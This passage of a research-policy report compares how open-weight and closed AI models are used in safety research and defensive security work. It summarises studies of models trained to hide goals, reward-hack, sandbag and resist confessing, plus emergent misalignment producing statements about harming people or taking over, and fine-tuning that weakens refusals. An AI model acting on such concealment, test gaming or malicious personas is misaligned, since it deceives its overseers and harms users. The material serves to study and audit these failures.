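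The contrast between open and closed models is partly a result of the method. The team excluded papers that only prompted open models, so it was bound to find more varied uses in the rest. But it did not filter the papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 this way, and still found only prompting. This is good evidence that researchers outside the laboratories rarely did more than prompt closed models.

Prompting can still produce safety research. The closed-model papers included tests of bias, false statements and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. One of the eight fine-tuning papers reported weakening GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with a handful of hostile training examples, without access to the model's weights.

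Universities contributed to 87% of the open-model papers and companies to 50%, with 35% involving both. Universities rarely have the money to train a large model from scratch, so they gain a lot when someone else releases one. They also publish more papers than other organisations, which Miller and colleagues think is the main reason for their large share. According to CSET's summary, 64% of the papers had authors at American organisations and 38% at Chinese ones, including some with both.

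Those percentages describe where the authors worked, which may differ from where their models came from. The team's counts by model family add up to 163 of the 258 papers for American models and 17 for Chinese ones, but that ratio depends largely on the choice of families and the cap of 100 papers per family.

### What the CSET figures leave open

The 27% for examination, about 70 papers, is a share of only the papers that needed weights, because the team kept no others. It does not measure how much safety research, or AI research generally, looks inside models. The figures also cannot show how much safety research would stop if nobody published weights.

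Miller and colleagues also classified papers by technique rather than purpose. A researcher who reads activations may be looking for signs of deception or trying to improve a model's performance, and both count as examination. Work on making a model refuse dangerous requests more reliably could fall under fine-tuning or modification, alongside work unrelated to safety.

Of the 174 papers that involved fine-tuning, 149 reported training a model on new data, typically to improve its knowledge and performance. Research teams taught models Chinese vocabulary, mathematics and college-level science. One team, at Ohio State University, produced a chemistry model that beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Such work may be useful, but it doesn't improve safety, and some of it could make a model more useful to criminals. Compression similarly helps both poor universities and criminals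 by letting them run models on cheap hardware.

Searching titles and abstracts may have tilted the sample further towards this kind of work. A team that has built a medical version of Llama 2 has good reason to name the model in its title, whereas a team studying how models store facts may write only "language models". The papers that the search missed may therefore have used models differently, although Miller and colleagues see no reason to think so.

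The models are also old and mostly small. The newest families date from April 2024, and most models have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. None was released with its training data, so the sample provides no evidence about fully open models such as Ai2's Olmo. Hugging Face has since retired the leaderboard that the team used to choose families, so nobody can apply exactly the same method to newer models.

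Even a perfect count of uses would not show how much benefit a model's release added. If Meta had kept Llama 2 private, some of the 58 teams that needed its weights could have used Mistral or Falcon, and others might have dropped their projects. The teams rarely report in their papers what they would have done without Llama 2.

### Which models researchers use now

Citation counts are a poor guide to which models researchers use, because many papers cite a model only as background. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, examined 522,248 papers that cited AI models and used software to judge from the text around each citation whether the researchers had run the model, altered it or merely referred to it. They found that citations overstated actual use by 160% over the latest five years, or 26 citations for every 10 uses.

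*Position* (2025), an article on language models in health care, counted papers posted up to June 2024 that named particular models in their titles or abstracts. Of 6,198 papers in all fields, 2,982 named only closed models, 2,283 named only open ones and 933 named both. Open models were a common subject by then, but naming a model doesn't prove that the researchers ran it.

Trišović and colleagues counted only real use and found that 78% of the models scientists had adopted since 2019 were open. Scientists customised open models in 40% of cases, compared with 18% for closed ones. However, most of this use involved models that process images, and nearly three-quarters of the models adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters. The figures are therefore weak evidence about research on large language models, where the use of closed models was growing much faster.

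The best recent count for language models is in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026). Dunivin, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, searched the full text of 21 million articles for model names and trained software to distinguish use of a model from mere mention. He found 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors had used a language model, either as a tool or as the subject of study.

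Dunivin split the papers into those that used one model family and those that used several. Single-family papers are more often applied work that uses a model as a tool, while papers with several families are more often research on AI itself. Dunivin calls this a crude proxy, and safety research probably falls into both groups, since a jailbreak test may cover a dozen models while an interpretability study may look closely at one. This table gives the share of papers in each group that used a given family in the first half of 2026.

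| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI, mostly closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (Meta) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma (Google) | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

American models still lead, mainly because of OpenAI's closed models. Among papers that used an open model from a single family, about 25% used Llama, Gemma or gpt-oss, and 60.5% used a Chinese model. Among papers that used several families, the share using Llama fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in 2026. Dunivin expects the use of gpt-oss to rise in the coming year, because papers are published some time after researchers choose their models.

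Much of the growth in the use of Chinese models comes from researchers in China. Dunivin estimated the chance that a single-family paper would use each kind of model in 2026, adjusting for differences between research fields. Papers with a Chinese institution had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% for papers with no visible link to China. Papers without such a link had an 18.5% chance of using an open model from elsewhere, about twice their chance of using a Chinese one.

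Researchers outside China who pick a single open model still seem to prefer American and European ones. The evidence is incomplete, because Dunivin could identify an institution's country for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that relied on Qwen. The figures also don't show why researchers chose the models they did. Some may distrust Chinese models, and others may choose out of habit.

### What people download and adapt

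Download counts are more up to date than publications, but they include everyone from hobbyists to banks. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. Lambert runs a campaign for more American open models, so he has an interest in showing that America is behind, although the download data are public or come from Hugging Face.

American models had 177 million of the 339 million downloads recorded by March 2025, or 52%. A year later they had 723 million of 2.04 billion, or 35%, while Chinese models had 1.15 billion. Chinese models overtook the American total in late July 2025, about when the White House published its Action Plan. American models continued to lose ground over the next eight months, so the plan's endorsement evidently had no quick effect on which models people downloaded, though eight months is a short time to plan, train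 and release a new model.

The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports that in 2025, Chinese models received 44.2% of downloads of models less than a year old, and American models received 27.9%. At the end of 2022, the American share of all Hugging Face downloads was above 60%.

Adaptations, meaning new models made by fine-tuning or otherwise altering a published one, are closer to what researchers do with weights. Lambert and Brand excluded repackaged copies and adaptations with five or fewer downloads. Chinese models were the starting point for 10% of new adaptations in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026, nearly all of them based on Qwen. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports a total of more than 100,000 Qwen adaptations on Hugging Face.

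These are rough measures. According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, Hugging Face counts any web request to a model's files as a download. A company's automated tests may therefore add thousands of downloads for the same small model, while a laboratory that downloads a large model and studies it for a year may add only one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and Qwen's lead depends heavily on them.

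The rankings change when individual models of similar size are compared. Of the seven size classes Lambert and Brand used, four had an American model as the most downloaded in May 2026. In the class from 100 to 250 billion parameters, the larger gpt-oss model had 37.8 million downloads, about six times as many as the runner-up. Two of the other leaders were Llama models from 2024, which shows how long people keep using a model once they have built on it. American developers can therefore still win many users with a single release.

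Popularity is a poor measure of research value. Ai2's models had 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, while the Qwen family had accumulated 942 million over its lifetime. But Ai2's models come with their training data, so they allow experiments that Qwen's do not. If a few dozen teams ran such experiments, their downloads would barely change the totals.

### The missing count of safety research

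None of these counts separates safety research from the rest, and nobody appears to have published a count of which models safety or interpretability papers used. *Whose Safety?* (2026) comes closest, and it breaks safety papers down by subject. Papers on interpretability and on understanding models fell from 55.9% of the total in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while papers on attacks, defences and ways of limiting what models can do rose from 18% to 60%.

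The share of safety research that needs weights could be well above or below a third, because a paper's subject doesn't determine whether the work needs them. Some efforts to understand models rely on prompts alone, and some attacks use gradients, which a researcher can calculate only with access to the model's internals.

A proper count would start with safety papers chosen for their aims, including those that laboratories and independent researchers post online without submitting them to a journal. For each paper, researchers would record every model and version used, its developer, and whether its weights were public at the time. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) does part of this for science in general. It separates papers that only cite a model from those whose authors ran or modified it, and records whether each model was open when they adopted it. Researchers would also need to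 ask, as Miller and colleagues did for fine-tuning, whether the same work could have been done through a closed model's API.

This would give the share of safety research that uses American weights, but not the benefit those weights added. Estimating that benefit would also require listing the other open models of similar size and ability that were available when the work began, and then checking whether other researchers reproduced the results on a stronger closed model or a developer used them to make a product safer.

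Miller and colleagues have published their annotations, so relabeling their 242 papers by purpose would be an easy first step. This would show how many were about safety, but it would miss everything published since 2024, including all the research on gpt-oss and Olmo 3.

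## Interpretability and alignment experiments that used open weights

Individual experiments give a better idea of what researchers learn about safety from open weights than counts of papers, which measure only how often researchers use them. This holds if one checks which model the researchers used, what having the weights let them do, and whether a laboratory could have done the same work alone.

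### Searching for a planted goal

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published in March 2025 by Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues, comes closest to a controlled test of access. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers (reward hacking), and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden goal, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that some teams used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into parts that people can label, and traced the behaviour to the training data.

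Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, and nobody can repeat the game with people who already know the answer. The organisers also shared the model privately, so the result supports structured access at least as much as open release. In one respect it supports structured access more, because tracing a behaviour to the training data requires having that data, and most open-weight releases leave it out.

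A later game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues was about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access (prompts and replies only) was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues, who include Anthropic staff and fellows, built an audit that anyone can repeat. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some copies subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others wrote code that passed its tests by cheating and presented it as a full solution. The team planted each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing it, and used two methods of training the models not to confess, which gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

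The investigator, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The team ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
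| Text completion with a helper model | The helper writes many fragments of plain text, and the target continues them | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | The target writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | The helper chooses the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | An automated auditing program supplies summaries of its own conversations with the target | 30.9% |
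| Honesty steering | Software alters the target's activations to make its replies more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not read activations. The five that do helped mainly with models trained on invented documents and given the weaker training against confession. On those models, their average success rate was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models given the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

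These results weaken the claim that researchers must look inside a model to find out what is wrong with it. However, the best tools need more control than a chat window gives, because they set the exact text the model receives, including the start of its own reply. Anyone who runs the weights has that control, but users of a closed model have it only if the provider allows it.

The agent also used some tools badly. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. For the model that cheated its tests, a sparse autoencoder flagged features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A better investigator might get more out of the same information. The agent used a sparse autoencoder more successfully in one case, detecting a planted bias against AI regulation in eight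 of 16 runs, compared with one of 16 using chat alone, although two of the helper-model tools raised this to 15.

Prompting works best when a model mentions its hidden behaviour. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for biases about race, gender and age that researchers had planted in models answering clinical questions. The more often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, the more often the agent found it by prompting alone (correlation 0.79). The results from Llama do not yet show that tools that read activations help most with models that never mention the hidden behaviour, though one would expect them to.

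Open weights mainly made this experiment repeatable. Anthropic could have planted the same behaviours in Claude, but other groups could not then have rerun the audit or tried their own tools on the models. A Chinese model could have served much of the same purpose, and the team also released versions based on Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B. But Llama was larger, and the company Goodfire had already published sparse autoencoders for it.

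### A discovery that did not need weights

Researchers have studied emergent misalignment in both closed and open models. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements that it wanted to harm people or take over the world, though no such statements appeared in the training examples. OpenAI's researchers later trained a version of GPT-4o on bad car-maintenance advice, and it suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

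Betley and colleagues made the discovery through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without access to GPT-4o's weights. They also tested an open Qwen model, which other researchers could examine directly. Their work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

The effect is smaller than its best-known examples suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions after seeing which produced interesting behaviour. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on those questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

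The API did not show what had changed inside the model, so other teams reproduced the effect in small open models to find out. Wang and colleagues summarise two of these studies. Edward Turner and colleagues produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. In models with 14 billion parameters, the share of misaligned replies reached 40%, while 99% of replies remained coherent.

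Turner and colleagues also showed how small a change is enough. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If W is a table of weights with d rows and d columns, LoRA replaces it with

W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. Only B and A change during training. With d = 5,000 and r = 1, that means 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with r = 1 in a single table. A change this simple is much easier to analyse than one spread over the whole model.

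Anna Soligo and colleagues then looked for the change in the activations. They averaged a model's activations over misaligned replies and over aligned ones, then subtracted the aligned average from the misaligned one to get a direction. Adding this direction to an aligned model's activations made the model misaligned, and removing it from several different misaligned models made them more aligned.

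### How a sparse autoencoder works

A direction like Soligo's shows where two sets of replies differ, but it may mix many concepts together. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate them. The researcher first records a model's activations h at one layer while the model processes a large amount of text. She then trains a second, much simpler network on these recordings, in two stages:

1. An encoder turns h into a long list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list is much longer than h itself.
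2. A decoder tries to rebuild h from those strengths: ĥ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b_dec. Each feature i has a fixed direction vᵢ, and fᵢ is how strongly the feature is active.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. One way to limit the nonzero strengths is to keep only the k largest for each token. One published autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 features, of which 64 are active at a time.

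Suppose h has only two numbers and the autoencoder has learned three directions: v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The activations h = (1.2, 1.6) equal both 1.2v₁ + 1.6v₂, which uses two features, and 2v₃, which uses one. Training favours the description with fewer features. If v₃ is active mainly on sarcastic text, the researcher labels it "sarcasm".

The label is a guess based on correlation. Sarcasm may simply tend to appear alongside whatever the model is really using. To test whether the feature affects behaviour, the researcher changes the activations while the model is running:

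h' = h + αv

Here v is the feature's direction and α sets the strength of the change. In the example, α = 3 along v₃ turns (1.2, 1.6) into (3, 4), which makes the feature two and a half times as strong. Setting α = −2 gives (0, 0), which removes the feature. If the replies become more sarcastic with α = 3 and less sarcastic with α = −2, the direction has a causal effect on sarcasm.

A large enough α will disrupt any model, so researchers also measure how many replies become incoherent. They also need to test other directions, because steering along almost any direction might make a model behave strangely. Recording and steering activations both require access to them, through either the weights or structured access.

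### OpenAI's explanation

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI applied this method to GPT-4o itself. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer, using part of GPT-4o's original training data. They then used 44 prompts likely to reveal misalignment to compare each feature's strength before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They chose 1,000 features that had become more active, steered the model with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effects, allowing at most 10% of replies to be incoherent.

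The strongest feature was the "toxic persona". In ordinary text it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chats it was active on jailbreaks that have a model play a character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

According to the OpenAI team, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training data. Fine-tuning on bad advice rewards any change that makes bad advice more likely, including strengthening a villainous character. This also strengthens the character's other behaviour, so the model becomes malicious even on subjects that the fine-tuning examples did not cover.

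A developer could use the toxic-persona feature as an early warning of misalignment. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the feature was already noticeably more active, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. The test detected misalignment only when bad examples made up at least 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. The misalignment was also easy to undo, as 35 small training steps on secure code reduced the insecure-code model's score to 0.1%.

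Only OpenAI could have done this work on GPT-4o, because it had the weights and the training data. But an outside team had found the problem first, and others were studying it in open models at the same time. Wang and colleagues say these parallel studies corroborate their own. They also acknowledge that theirs was an easy case, because they already knew which behaviour to look for and how to trigger it.

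### Tools released for American open models

Training sparse autoencoders for every layer of a large model would be too expensive for most universities, but Google has done it for its own open models. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes the first set, for Gemma 2. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* announced a second set in December 2025, covering every size of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To make the second set, Google stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. Google says the first set made possible studies of false statements, information that models withhold, and safer training methods.

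The sets also contain transcoders, which take the input of one of a model's processing blocks and predict that block's output, whereas sparse autoencoders rebuild the activations they receive. Researchers can use a transcoder as a more readable substitute for the block and follow how features in one layer activate features in later ones.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a free library for circuit tracing. A user enters a prompt, and the software draws a graph of the features that contributed to the answer and the links between them. If the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains a certain city, the graph might show features for the state becoming active before features for its capital. The user can then change a feature's strength and see whether the answer changes. Anthropic fellows first used the library on Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's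 Llama 3.2 1B. The Gemma graphs used transcoders from Google's first set. *The Residual Stream*, a newsletter from Neuronpedia, the site that hosts the graphs, reports a later version of the library with better support for new models.

Outsiders could not have tried the method on Claude, but open models from two of Anthropic's competitors let them check and improve it.

Some of that checking has been unfavourable to the tools. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares Google's tools with components that the models already contain, and finds those components nearly as easy to interpret. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", meaning that a researcher could have found them by looking at the model's own basic units,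 without training a separate network. If that is right, the tools are less valuable than the effort behind them suggests. Developers benefit from knowing this before they come to rely on the tools for safety checks, and outsiders could find it out only because both the models and the tools were public.

### What outsiders found about emergent misalignment

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn and the Lamarr Institute repeated OpenAI's analysis on three American open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B) and one Chinese one (Qwen2.5 7B). They used Google's autoencoders for the Gemma models and a set published by two other researchers for Llama and Qwen, so they did not have to train any themselves.

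The team fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Afterwards, 17% to 35% of replies to Betley's eight questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% after training on good advice. The same kinds of features became more active as in GPT-4o, including those for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation. Features for refusals and the model's role as an assistant became weaker.

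Steering some of these features changed the models' behaviour. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one feature related to jailbreaks made 62% of replies misaligned, far more than any of the fine-tuning had. Weakening a different feature in misaligned versions of Gemma 2 reduced the rate of misaligned replies to about 1%. But only about a fifth of the features the team had picked as likely causes produced misalignment, and those whose activity had risen most were no more likely to do so.

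The researchers also steered with 50 randomly chosen features per model. In Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, this produced misaligned replies 0.06% to 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features the team had selected. The selection was clearly better than chance, though most of the selected features had little effect.

If the villainous characters come from the original training data, training on stories about villains might make a model misaligned. OpenAI's paper had left this question open, and Vetter and colleagues then tested it. They searched a million web pages for text that strongly activated the relevant features and found many stories about domination and evil characters. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that an AI model had written from the same material did. The form of the examples,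 or something about AI-written text, therefore matters as well as the subject. For developers deciding what to remove from their training data, this suggests that filtering out stories about villains would not be enough.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Muhammad Haseeb and Muhammad Tahir of Lahore University of Management Sciences searched a much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, for the attention heads responsible for misalignment. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token to another. Haseeb and Tahir made three misaligned versions of the model, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. For each of 368 heads, they copied its output from the misaligned version into the original model and measured how far the activations moved in the misaligned direction. Three heads were among the five with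 the largest effect in all three versions.

They then did the reverse, replacing the outputs of the top five heads in each misaligned version with outputs from the original model.

| Version | Misaligned replies | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

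The random heads came from the same layers, so the reduction depended on which heads the researchers replaced. But the test used only nine prompts, with 16 replies to each, and the medical result is the weakest. Even so, a university team carried out a detailed causal experiment on a model small enough to run on a personal computer, and did not need an American model to do it.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that activations recorded before narrow fine-tuning predicted how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This finding could help before any harm is done. Someone with only a fine-tuning API could not have made those recordings.

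### Do the results hold for larger models?

The main objection to this research is that a small open model may work differently from the closed models that cause the most concern. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this objection with models trained on insecure code. They reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, then tried 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, training each twice from different random starting points. For every model, they compared a version trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code by having each complete 240 unfinished sentences.

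Only two of the 12, the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned both times. Three others, including Llama 3.1 70B, did so once, and the rest, including the gpt-oss models, never did. The effect was generally stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67.

Differences between the experiments probably explain much of the apparent contradiction between this result and Turner's and Vetter's findings in models a tenth of that size or smaller. Training on bad medical or financial advice tends to have a stronger effect than training on insecure code. Vetter and colleagues used the eight questions known to produce high rates of misalignment. They also found that misalignment appears late in training, and they updated their models about 340 times, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein made 43 updates with larger batches.

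Small models can therefore reproduce the phenomenon, but not under all the conditions that produce it in large models. A researcher who had trained only a small Llama model on insecure code might have concluded that it was safe to train GPT-4o on the same code.

Large open models have been better substitutes. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code made GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B less aligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of the problem that standard tests miss. When researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and harmless examples, the models seemed well behaved until the prompt contained instructions related to coding. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern.

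All the open models that matched GPT-4o in these three studies are Chinese. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) also cites DeepSeek R1 as a release that enabled independent safety research on a model near the frontier. The paper is mainly about safeguards that survive release, and experiments on those also need open weights. American developers have given outside researchers fewer large open models for studying questions that depend on size. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would have been large enough, but Schreiber and Goldstein did not include it.

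Experiments on open models have also led to a remedy that works on a closed one. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of open models during training and found that the models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. OpenAI doesn't let customers save copies of GPT-4o as often, so the researchers tried the closest equivalent, training it with a much smaller step size. That removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task.

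This is good evidence that findings can transfer from open models to closed ones, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are now old. The comparisons don't include any of the frontier systems of late 2026, which go through far more reinforcement learning and often work for hours on their own. People outside the laboratories don't yet know whether the same features and remedies matter in those systems.

### What a laboratory can do alone

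OpenAI's team could run experiments that would have been difficult or impossible for outsiders. It tested a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests and found little difference in the results. It also produced emergent misalignment in o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before answering, by rewarding it for bad advice. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

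In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating in programming tasks, a problem that arises in a developer's ordinary work. The model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but it became more deceptive on other tests, and its toxic-persona feature was more active than in a comparison model. The feature's activity was a warning sign that the main test had missed. Outsiders could run similar experiments on open models, but only the developer can check a closed model for such signs while it is still in training.

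Laboratories are therefore better placed to study their newest models and the effects of their own training methods. Outsiders have contributed the original discovery, comparisons of many models from different developers, and criticism of the laboratories' tools.

The developers of the open models in these studies also did not publish their training data, a gap that releasing more weights alone would not fill. Vetter and colleagues had to search a public collection of web pages instead, so they could not establish which documents had taught the models about villains. A fully open model such as Ai2's Olmo 3 would remove that obstacle, but its largest version has 32 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect of insecure code to be consistent above 200 billion. To trace that effect to its source, outsiders would need a fully open model several times larger than Olmo 3.

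## Tests of open models on defensive security work

A defender who finds and repairs a software flaw benefits at once, while findings from interpretability research may take years to make a product safer. The industry letter of July 2026 promised mainly this immediate kind of benefit when it claimed that defenders need strong models of their own. Since 2025, a government contest, several security companies and a few research groups have tested AI models on defenders' everyday jobs. Open models did well on narrow tasks that people had set up for them, but the best published results for searching large programs still come from closed models.

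### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 tasks based on widely used open-source programs, such as the network tools curl and Wireshark. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to one. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them written by hand so that the answers would not be in the models' training data. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

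DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which uses the organisers' full database, instead counts 25 unplanted flaws, of which the teams patched 12. These totals combine the results of seven systems, so a user of any one of them should expect less.

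DARPA gave the average cost as $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, whether it is a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, a verdict on somebody else's report, or a bundle linking these. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which implies about 2,400 successful submissions, so many of them must concern the same flaws. The total spending works out to about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws.

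Six of the seven teams spent less than that per accurate patch, because the pooled total includes seven systems doing much of the same work. This table uses figures from Zhang and colleagues, and its last column divides each team's spending by its number of accurate patches.

| Team | Total spending | Spending on language models | Accurate patches | Cost per accurate patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
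| Team Atlanta (winner) | $103,300 | $29,400 | 31 of 37 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | $39,600 | $21,100 | 19 of 24 | $2,100 |
| Theori | $31,800 | $11,500 | 20 of 63 | $1,600 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $75,400 | $12,200 | 14 of 60 | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | $57,800 | $2,900 | 11 of 11 | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $39,800 | $1,100 | 3 of 4 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | $7,800 | $600 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |

Theori's patches were the cheapest, but two-thirds of those it submitted were wrong or redundant. In a real project, the maintainers would have had to find and reject them.

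Zhang and colleagues also checked how hard the planted flaws were. An ordinary fuzzer, aimed at the right parts of each program, found 34 of the 63. Two simple coding agents running on the closed model Claude 3.7 Sonnet were given proof of each flaw and together repaired 36. Running one of the agents on the whole set cost only $120. But reviewers who read the patches that had passed every automatic check rejected 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's. Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did.

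The contestants' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit these discoveries mainly to language models. For 15 of the flaws, the task had pointed the system to a recent change in the code.

### Which models the contestants used

The contest provides little evidence about open models because only one of the seven teams, Team Atlanta, ran one in the final. All seven relied on closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports that Theori mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Team Atlanta's open model was a version of Meta's Llama that the team had fine-tuned to select the code a patching agent should read. In the organisers' incomplete logs, the team's custom models account for about 3 million of its 4.7 billion tokens, or less than 0.1%.

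Zhang and colleagues attribute this to incentives. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $50,000 in credits to every team over the contest, while fine-tuning an open model was expensive and might not have worked. The result therefore doesn't show that open models would have failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest a separate track for open models in future contests.

DARPA said that all seven teams would publish their systems' code, so Cybersecurity Dive calls the systems open-source AI. A hospital that downloads one still has to connect it to a language model, and the teams built and tuned their systems for closed models. The hospital could use an open model instead, but nobody in the contest measured how much worse the system would perform.

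By March 2026, the finalists had gone on to find 83 flaws in more than 30 real software projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000 of the $1.4 million that DARPA set aside for this stage. Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to take part, and Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Publishing more weights would not remove the red tape that one of Theori's researchers described to Cybersecurity Dive as the biggest limitation.

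### Small models and the flaws that Mythos found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it so that selected organisations could repair their software before criminals had similar tools. Anthropic said the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. If small open models can find the same flaws, defenders have less need for the restricted model, and restricting it does less to keep criminals from finding those flaws.

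AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and fixing software flaws, soon tested this. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, used two flaws that Anthropic had showcased, a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. He gave eight cheap models, six of them open-weight, the function that contained each flaw and some explanation of what the function did.

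All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw, a common kind in which a program copies data into a space that may be too small. They included OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model, which cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw involves arithmetic that goes wrong only in unusual cases. Only the larger gpt-oss model explained it fully, and it also suggested essentially the same fix that OpenBSD had made. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but described the OpenBSD code as robust.

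A reader then pointed out that the smaller gpt-oss model still reported the FreeBSD flaw when given the repaired code. Fort reran the test on that code and found that most of the models made the same mistake.

In a follow-up, Fort, in *System Over Model*, gave models the whole file of 1,653 lines instead of one function. A simple program ran each model in three stages:

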